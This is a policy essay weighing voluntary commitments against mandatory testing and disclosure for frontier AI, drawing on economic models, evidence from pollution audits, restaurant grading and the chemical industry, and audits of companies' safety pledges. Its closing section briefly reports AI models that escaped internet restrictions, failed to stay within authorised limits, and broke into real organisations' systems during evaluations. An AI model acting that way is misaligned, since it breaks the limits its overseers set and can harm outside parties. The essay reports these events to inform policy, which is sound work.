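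In a simple example, five developers have models with safety scores from 1 to 5. Customers know the range of scores but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, customers assume that every model is average, a 3, so the developers with a 4 and a 5 publish to show that theirs are better. The remaining three models average 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. The last two average 1.5, so the developer with a 2 also publishes. Customers can then infer that the only developer that hasn't published has the 1.

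Milgrom's proof doesn't need these steps. A seller never leaves a buyer with too low an opinion of the product, because it could show the facts. A sensible buyer's opinions are right on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either.

If frontier AI worked this way, there would be little need for a law requiring disclosure. But the result fails under several conditions:

- Sellers can lie. Milgrom suggests that product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws would keep reports honest, so even voluntary disclosure may need a law against false claims.
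- Buyers can't tell whether a seller is hiding anything. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers tests that are sometimes inconclusive, which lets sellers with bad results pass as sellers with no result. Suppose 40 of 100 developers know their models are safe, 40 know theirs are dangerous, and 20 have unclear results, half of them on safe models. The first 40 publish. Ten of the 60 silent developers have safe models, so a buyer gives a silent developer a one-in-six chance of being safe instead of none.
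- Buyers can't absorb everything. If a buyer can take in only a few of the results, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones. The buyer can infer that the rest are no better than the worst one reported, but not how bad they are.
- Publishing is expensive. If it cost the equivalent of 1.25 points in the five-developer example, the developers with 4 and 5 would still publish and the other three would stay silent. For AI companies, the cost might be lost trade secrets or evidence for a lawsuit.
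- Buyers don't care about the danger. A firm that wants a coding assistant may not mind much if the same model could help a stranger make a weapon.
- Buyers aren't suspicious enough, a possibility that economists have tested in the laboratory.

The result depends mainly on buyers knowing when information is missing. Frontier AI meets that condition poorly, since a developer can skip a government test without telling anyone. A fairly modest law could help by requiring developers to list every test they ran and say which results they withheld. Buyers could then draw their own conclusions. The law would do less to prevent harm to third parties, since buyers may have no reason to act on information about risks to others.

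### A race for one prize

The two-developer game would change if one release could settle the competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that the first team to build a very powerful AI wins the race. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, e. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

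If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the importance of skill and e is the enmity between teams. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Lowering the enmity between two teams to 0.5 reduces the risk to zero. More information usually increases the risk. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 learn their own capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, whether or not they also learn each other's. These patterns have exceptions. For example, adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal.

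The most capable team wins in all three cases, so cutting corners makes the race more dangerous without changing the winner. An enforceable minimum level of safety would remove the danger without leaving the most capable team worse off. This is a strong argument for a mandate, but it relies on a model that omits the cost of testing and any benefit from having AI sooner.

The finding about information complicates the case for publishing test results, which helps customers but can also show rivals how close the race is. A testing body could publish what it found about safeguards and give capability scores only to officials. That would be harder for skills such as hacking, which are both dangerous and commercially useful.

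The main assumption of these formal models is that there is one prize and one winner. That doesn't describe the market in 2026, where several developers earn money at once and release one model after another. This assumption would become more realistic if automated AI research gave one company a lead that nobody else could close.

### Pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) also models a race, and reaches a conclusion more favourable to the voluntary side. Two developers compete for a prize of 10,000 that takes about 100 steps to reach. At each step, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost 1, or skip them and move 1.5 times as fast. The two also share an income of 4 per step in proportion to their speed. A developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose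 everything it has gained. The researchers then calculate which strategies would become common among 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing best.

At that speed, the chance of a disaster determines whether there is anything for a regulator to fix.

| Chance of disaster | What developers do | What is best for them as a group | Effect of punishing all corner-cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cut corners | Cutting corners | Can suppress useful innovation |
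| 33% to 78% | Cut corners | Taking precautions | Can make them safer |
| Above 78% | Take precautions | Taking precautions | Little or none |

Developers who cut corners reach prizes 1.5 times as fast as careful developers, so they can lose 33% of those prizes and still do equally well. More generally, if an unsafe developer is s times as fast as a careful one, the middle range runs from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s). *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same boundaries and treats races outside them as needing no regulation.

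Punishing all corner-cutting is a problem because a regulator may not know the risk in advance. Han and colleagues therefore model a pledge to take precautions, which developers can offer each other and which binds them only if both accept. Developers that refuse can cut corners without penalty, but those that sign and then cheat lose speed as punishment from either the other developer or an outside institution. In the main example, the penalty reduces a cheating developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful developer.

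At low risk, most developers move fast and refuse the safety pledge. In the lower part of the middle range, the most common developers are those who sign, keep their word and punish cheats. Refusing gives no advantage there, because developers willing to sign also cut corners when their rival refuses. At higher risks, most developers take precautions without signing. At low risk, pledges work better than a system in which any developer can be punished, because they allow fast development that punishment would suppress if it were effective and did little harm to the developer imposing it. In the middle range, pledges produce more safety than that system when punishing does a lot of harm to the developer that imposes it. But when punishment is inefficient, some developers may sign and cheat.

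Developers can choose whether to sign these pledges, but are bound by them once they do. The White House accord has no comparable penalty for breaking it, so the model lends it little support. It lends more support to enforceable contracts, provided that someone can detect a breach. In the model, developers know when a partner has cut corners, but in practice outsiders usually know much less about what happens inside an AI company.

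An even bigger problem is that a disaster in this model harms only the developer that took the risk. A frontier AI system that helped someone attack a power grid would harm many people outside the race. If each disaster also did outsiders damage worth nine times the prize, the risk of disaster below which cutting corners benefits everyone would fall from 33% to about 3%. Much of what counts as over-regulation in the model would then be reasonable protection.

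The model is also a better argument against penalising risk-taking than against compulsory evaluation. Evaluation takes time and money, but it is one of the few ways a regulator could learn how high the risk is. Han and colleagues point out that vaccine developers must show evidence of safety before they can collect their prize, while the winner of an AI race can usually deploy its system straight away. A licensing law would put AI developers in much the same position as vaccine makers, a case the researchers leave for future work.

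## Experiments and comparisons from other industries

Formal models show which quantities matter but not how large they are. Researchers have measured some of these quantities outside AI, including how often auditors lie for the companies that pay them and how customers react to published scores. The best evidence comes from an experiment with polluting factories in India.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

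Since 1996 Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, although the rules were otherwise strict on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could disqualify it for false reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

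The researchers and the board changed the rules for a random half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-test 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers re-tested some of them too near the end of the experiment.

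Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% exceeded it in the re-tests. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit.

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Re-tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules and not from better auditors.

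Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the board punishes hardest, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

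The experiment raises problems for both sides of the AI debate. Gujarat's old system required audits, yet about three in ten plants filed none in a given year, and the board considered the audits it did receive useless for enforcement. A government may learn very little from a law that requires an audit but lets the company choose and pay the auditor. Honest reports also mattered because the board could act on them. It had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. Honest evaluations of AI models might change much less if the agency receiving them had no power over a release.

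Developers choose their own evaluators under the White House accord and OpenAI's contracts, and Anthropic's draft bill would let them pay the evaluators. The Gujarat results are a warning about all three arrangements, but they don't show which part of the reform helped most, because the researchers made all the changes at once. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and her colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. A well-paid auditor could still take money for a false report if nobody re-tested the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, even an auditor facing re-tests would benefit from a reputation for leniency.

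An AI agency could copy the re-tests fairly easily, for example by having CAISI repeat a random fifth of private evaluators' work. But two teams testing the same AI model may get different results because one was better at drawing out what it can do, whereas two chemists who sample the same chimney a few days apart should get similar readings. Until competent evaluators can reproduce each other's results, the agency can't reliably use a re-test to tell a dishonest evaluator from a less skilful one.

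### Customers and published results

Honest results might also have an effect through customers, if buyers avoided models with bad or unpublished scores. The theorem that silence reveals bad news assumes that buyers are suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption with a laboratory game in which one player, the sender, decides whether to reveal private information to another, the receiver. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information. Withholding worked because many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence. On average, senders accurately predicted what receivers would do, and they decided how much to withhold accordingly.

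Receivers made this mistake when they had no repeated feedback. Customers choosing an AI model get similarly little feedback, because they rarely learn what a developer's unpublished tests showed. A bank with its own security department is probably harder to fool than a laboratory volunteer, and it can ask for the results before it signs a contract. Even so, the experiment is good evidence against relying on customers to notice missing tests and strengthens the case for requiring developers to list the tests they ran.

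In January 1998, Los Angeles County similarly began requiring restaurants to display the results of their hygiene inspections. The county's supervisors had voted for the rule a month after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens in November 1997. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the scores. Under the new rule, a restaurant with at least 90 points out of 100 received an A, one in the 80s a B, and one in the 70s a C.

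Cities in the county could decide when to adopt the rule. Until a city did, its restaurants received grade cards but could choose whether to display them. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used the different adoption dates to compare mandatory and voluntary display at 13,544 restaurants. Hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points (5.3%) under mandatory display and by 3.25 points (3.9%) under voluntary display.

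Most of the gain came without compulsion, but it may still have been the effect of a regulatory threat, because most cities adopted the rule within a year and Jin and Leslie warn that restaurants may have been preparing for it. Government inspectors also visited every restaurant and scored it on the same scale, so the owner decided only whether to put the card in the window. A developer that can refuse the test itself has much more freedom. The study therefore supports letting developers choose whether to publish the results of a compulsory test more than it supports letting them choose whether to take one.

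Customers responded to the cards. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Under mandatory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by about 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Under voluntary display, restaurants with an A gained only 3.3%, and Jin and Leslie found no statistically significant difference between the effect of an A and the effects of lower grades. Customers therefore rewarded cleanliness more clearly when every restaurant had to show its grade. In the two-developer game, a similar response would reduce what a company gains by skipping a test. However, buyers of AI models may care little about risks to strangers, whereas diners have a personal reason to care about a dirty kitchen.

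A legal minimum without publicity had done less than the grade cards. According to Choices, inspectors could not punish a restaurant that scored above 60, and only a quarter of restaurants would have earned an A before the cards were introduced. A pass mark for AI models could have the same weakness, since a developer that passed would gain nothing from further safety work unless customers or officials could see the difference.

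Inspectors may have become more generous once a B could cost a restaurant money, so higher scores don't prove that kitchens became cleaner. Jin and Leslie therefore checked hospital records and found a 20% fall in admissions for food poisoning. This became the study's best-known result, but *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that it was unreliable.

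Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer record showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, they found nearly identical "effects" of grading, although none of those counties had changed its grading rules.

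*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply* (Jin and Leslie, 2019) defends the original conclusion. It reports a pronounced fall in foodborne illness in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but no significant fall compared with the rest of Southern California. The full title of the critics' response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019), also asks whether the grades did so by 20% across all of Southern California. Grade cards in Los Angeles are unlikely to have had that effect, and an outbreak that was already fading is a simpler explanation.

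Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on hygiene scores or revenue, so those findings still stand. But the hospital data were Jin and Leslie's main evidence that the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (2020), a study of the same inspections, concludes that seemingly minor features of a disclosure policy can promote regulatory capture. Changes in scoring can also raise scores. New criteria in July 1997 had already raised them by about 8 points, nearly twice the effect of the grade cards, presumably without making kitchens any cleaner. A rise in AI models' safety scores after a new law would be just as hard to interpret if the tests had changed at about the same time.

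Later evidence from New York is more encouraging. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports a study by Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg, of the Minnesota Integrated Food Safety Center. The study compared the five years before the city introduced letter grades with 2011 to 2015, and found that after grading began, the city's rate of salmonella infection fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. The evidence comes from only one city, though, so another change in New York at the time could explain part of the fall.

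Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after the Los Angeles study. In 61% of the debates Ho and colleagues identified, officials or commentators had cited the study's illness result, although nobody had re-examined it in 16 years. Legislators writing AI laws will probably have even fewer studies, and they should be cautious about relying on any single striking one.

Phillip Leslie has himself warned against applying the restaurant result everywhere. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005), he said that American health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the grading criteria were not ideal. AI developers could do this very efficiently by training a model on material close to the test. Keeping the test secret, as Hassabis proposes and the June executive order requires, makes this harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking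 whether the test is good.

### The chemical industry's promises

The closest precedent for a group of AI companies promising to behave well is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry started in 1989. Thousands of people had died after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The public tended to blame the whole industry, so a careful company could not protect its reputation alone.

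King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes a programme that all of the Chemical Manufacturers Association's roughly 180 members had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

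King and Lenox set out two opposing predictions about the programme. Some scholars thought it could work without penalties, because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, companies would adopt new norms, and meetings would spread good methods. Others expected careless companies to join for the publicity and then do little. Membership could make these companies look like the careful ones and, after an accident, let them cite the programme as proof that they had followed accepted practice. King and Lenox compared participants with non-participants and concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

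The comparison with non-participants matters because the industry was improving anyway. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports Lenox's view that chemical companies as a whole had been cleaning up, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. If a programme reports only its members' progress, that trend can be mistaken for the programme's effect. But unlike the plants in Gujarat, companies chose whether to join, so some of the difference between members and non-members may reflect who joined. *Policing Pollution* (1994), an Australian study of Responsible Care, had already identified collective action problems among the programme's weaknesses.

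The White House accord also lacks penalties, but it is stricter than early Responsible Care in calling for an outside auditor or evaluator. Its six signatories can also watch each other more closely than companies in a larger group could. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. This gives careful companies a reason to put pressure on careless ones, but it also encourages free-riding.

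By 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle, the chemical industry had tightened its programme by replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later said that his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise, and cited a federal government report in support. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says that successful programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, have someone impartial check compliance, and let members revise the rules. This history gives some reason for optimism about a weak first version of an AI programme, provided its members have time to improve it before a serious accident.

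The best example of successful self-regulation in King and Lenox's account is American nuclear power. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has twice shown its assessments to the federal regulator, which then conducted its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute's criticisms carried weight because it could call on a regulator with the power to close a plant.

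The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would have no such regulator behind it at first. It might also struggle to punish its members, because antitrust law often restricts how far competitors can penalise each other for breaking a collective agreement. Congress may have to authorise penalties if it wants an industry body to impose them.

### Confidential reports and neglected laws

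Aviation provides a good argument for voluntary methods. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. Someone who makes a mistake or notices a hazard can describe it to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone and removes identifying details before sharing the report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, generally won't fine people or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation that they report promptly. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

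Aviation's voluntary reporting system collects near misses that no inspector would have seen, and many of the people who report them would probably stay silent if they feared punishment. This supports the argument that legal exposure makes people less candid. But the reports can't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people stayed silent. Aviation also has compulsory accident investigations, licences and inspections. A similar reporting system for AI would fit well with a mandatory regime, and engineers might use it to report a model's strange behaviour before it hurt anyone.

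US safety reporting for self-driving cars began with voluntary disclosure and later added mandatory crash reports, a path AI companies may recognise. In 2017 the US Transportation Department invited developers to publish safety self-assessments, but they could decline or choose how much to disclose. In June 2021 the department's road-safety agency ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It didn't need a new law because it already had the power to demand safety information. In 2025 it loosened the order, partly by giving companies more time to report.

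The order produced records of individual crashes that regulators could investigate, which self-assessments had not done. But the records were not a reliable way to rank companies, because a company that drives more miles will usually have more crashes, and the order did not require matching mileage data. Incident reports under California's and New York's AI laws could mislead in the same way, because a developer with good monitoring and many users might report more incidents than one that rarely looks for them.

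A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results in a public registry, normally within a year of completion, and allows daily fines for those that don't. For more than a decade the authorities fined nobody, and many sponsors posted their results late or not at all. Likewise, if an AI agency has no staff to notice violations or is unwilling to sue, raising the maximum fine from $3 million to $300 million will change little.

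Licensing can also fail when the regulator depends on the company for its information. The FAA had to approve Boeing's 737 MAX before airlines could fly it, but it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. The aircraft had a new flight-control system that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and FAA officials did not fully understand how powerful the system had become. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 Congress strengthened the FAA's supervision of company employees who do certification work for the agency.

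Amodei has proposed a system like the FAA's for frontier models. The 737 MAX crashes are not a reason to reject the idea altogether, because flying on large airliners became extremely safe under the FAA, which had long delegated work to manufacturers. But delegation is risky when a product changes faster than officials' understanding of it, and AI developers usually know far more about a new model than anyone in government. As a result, the public could trust an approval more than the officials' knowledge of the model justifies.

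### Differences between AI and these industries

The Gujarat experiment had 473 plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas the White House accord has six signatories. If a regulator randomly assigned three of them to a new auditing system, the clearest possible ranking in its favour would have all three doing better than the other three. Even if the system had no effect, this would happen by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. The regulator could learn more by randomising individual evaluations, for instance which tests to repeat or which evaluator to assign to each new model.

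Random assignment also needs interchangeable auditors, but only a few organisations can competently test a frontier model, and they have different specialities. A regulator that assigned and paid for the work might first have to help create more of them. Existing evaluators may care more about their public reputation than Gujarat's auditors did, which could keep them honest. But they also depend on developers for access to models, and a developer could put pressure on them by withdrawing that access, even without withholding payment.

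Tests of AI models are also less settled than restaurant inspections. Los Angeles inspectors took off 5 points for food at the wrong temperature, 3 for evidence of cockroaches and 2 for a dirty toilet. Inspectors could still disagree, but they knew what to look for. Nobody has an equivalent list for a model's ability to deceive its operators. Requiring companies by law to publish a score helps customers much less when experts disagree about what the score means.

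The hardest difference to overcome is that the worst AI harms would be rare and severe. Ho and his colleagues, who had planned a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, found that food-poisoning admissions varied too much by chance for the trial to reliably detect even a 20% improvement. Catastrophic AI accidents should be far rarer than food poisoning. Even if each release carried a 3% risk of disaster, 100 releases would have about a 5% chance of passing without one. A long run of safe releases under either a voluntary or a mandatory regime would therefore be weak evidence that the regime was working.

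Researchers can instead measure things that happen more often, such as whether evaluators report bad results honestly and whether developers fix the problems they are told about. The Gujarat findings are the most likely to apply to frontier AI, because they depend only on auditors wanting repeat business and regulators not checking their work. The restaurant findings are less likely to apply, since they depend on customers who expect any harm to fall on them.

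## How far AI companies have kept voluntary commitments

AI companies have made public safety commitments since 2023, and researchers have checked whether the companies kept some of them. Most of these checks rely on documents that the companies chose to publish, so a low score can mean either that a company broke a commitment or that it did not publish evidence that it kept one.

### The White House commitments of 2023

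In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Other commitments covered public reporting, watermarks and research. The three-page document set up no way to check whether they complied.

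Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They adapted the method from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of openness. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence by 31 December 2024 that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. A promise to "advance privacy", for example, is hard to score consistently.

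The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%). The average slightly overstates how well the companies kept their commitments, because eight of the fourteen that got full marks for watermarking made no image or audio models and so had nothing to watermark. Without the watermarking commitment, the average falls to about 47%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The study reports an average of 17% for this commitment in its summary but 22.9% in its results. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but the tables show it with full marks. Counting Palantir as zero gives the 17% figure. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

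Three of the eight commitments bear directly on evaluation. Red-teaming had one of the lowest averages.

| Commitment | Average score | Most widely met part | Least widely met part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Using outside experts (8 of 16 companies) | Covering all the listed risks (2) |
| Information sharing | 53% | Joining a forum for sharing information (16) | Sharing non-public information with government (2) |
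| Public reporting | 64% | Describing what the model can do (16) | Publishing safety evaluations (5) |

Easy points raised the two higher averages considerably. Every company earned the forum point by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Without that point, the average for information sharing drops to 38%. Every company also described its model's abilities, which it would have done anyway to sell the model. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for publishing safety evaluations.

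### What a zero means

Most of the commitments did not oblige a company to publish anything, so a company could test its models thoroughly, tell nobody, and score zero for red-teaming. Security is even harder to score from what companies publish, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. Wang and her colleagues accept this but point out that each of the three security points was earned by at least one company, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

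Public reporting is different because the companies promised to publish, so a company that published no safety evaluations for a covered model broke its commitment. Even so, it's difficult to call all 11 missing reports breaches. The July 2023 signatories made their promises only for models more powerful than any then available, and the September group only for models more powerful than their own best, so companies could release weaker models without publishing a report.

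This kind of wording lets a company decide when a promise applies. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, calling it experimental, and published a safety report only weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model a frontier model. Both explanations may have been sincere, but people were using both models before any safety report had been published.

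The scoring could also be too lenient. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it had taken some constructive step, even if its other actions worked against the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores do not show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because the researchers did not score the companies as they were before July 2023 or similar companies that never signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and her colleagues think this is probably because the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The same problem arose with Responsible Care in the chemical industry. Researchers could still apply the 30 indicators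 to archived web pages from early 2023. If those scores were nearly as high, the commitments probably achieved little.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next major pledge was more specific and had a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Others had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company was to publish a safety framework that set danger thresholds and explained what it would do if a model reached them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the deadline as the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025.

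In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists 12 companies with a published framework and six with none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that eight of the 20 companies failed to keep the commitment, which puts compliance at 60%. That count matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung are included as failures.

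The missing frameworks were not published later in 2025 either; the number published was 12 in May and still 12 in December. In June 2026, nearly 16 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework. The institute was also still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

The Seoul record is better evidence than the White House scores, because a company that published nothing under the Seoul commitments broke its promise. It also gives some support to the view that vague drafting is the main problem with voluntary promises. Given a clear task and a deadline, all the leading American developers published something. The companies that didn't were mostly smaller or based outside the United States, and a voluntary regime has no way to make them publish.

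Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to check, but a company can do it without promising much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. The researchers say this may be natural in such a young field, but they found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. In xAI's framework, for example, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision, although the Seoul text required explicit processes for that situation.

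Whether companies follow their frameworks is even harder to find out. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reported in May 2025 that this was often unclear to customers, governments and the public, and that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. Anthropic has since let outsiders check some of its reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the company's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger of AI automating research, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. This kind of review is a useful check on the company's argument, but it doesn't establish whether staff followed the rules.

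### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover more than promises. It uses public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded each company against absolute standards using their own weights, and the index averages their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4.

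The Future of Life Institute's highest grade for any company was a B+ in information sharing and a C+ in risk assessment. Wang and her colleagues used a different method and found a similar gap between public reporting and red-teaming. Both results suggest that companies are better at writing about their models than at testing them, or at least than at showing that they have tested them.

The index depends much more on judgement than the White House study. In the White House study, a reader can look up why Nvidia got a point for internal red-teaming, but the institute keeps its individual experts' grades confidential. One of the seven experts runs Encode, an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The grades therefore summarise what informed critics think, and Anthropic's C+ doesn't measure the share of its promises it kept. The index's findings about written policies are easier to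 check. One is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit.

### Promises that companies rewrote

Anthropic's change was the most explicit. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to require it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Companies are most tempted to take risks when competition is close, so the pledge no longer applies when it would be most useful.

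A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. Anthropic's new policy also adds regular risk reports, and the index praises its commitments to third-party audits. But audits and reports are a poor substitute for a pause, because outsiders will have less reason to expect Anthropic to stop, even though they will know more about the danger.

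OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. A similar threat keeps both developers testing in the repeated two-developer game, but it works less well with many developers, because one careless company can release a dangerous model and give all the others a reason to relax their safeguards.

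These changes are also hard to reconcile with the promise all four companies made in Seoul "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. The companies could argue, probably correctly, that the text lets each of them set and change its own thresholds, but under that reading the promise barely constrains them.

A compliance audit would not catch any of this, because the auditor checks conduct against whichever version is in force. Assessing how reliable voluntary commitments are therefore requires comparing successive versions as well as checking conduct against the latest one. Companies seem mostly not to have replaced the pause pledges they dropped with something equally protective.

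### Pauses that no law required

Companies have nevertheless paused some of their work. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, the company announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations after its models broke into real organisations' systems during them, and it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

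GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example for the voluntary side. OpenAI tested its own model, disliked the result and gave up a planned release while its rivals were releasing new models every few weeks. The simple two-developer game would not have predicted that decision. Either the commercial gain from releasing the model was smaller than critics assume, or OpenAI expected to bear a large share of the damage if something went wrong.

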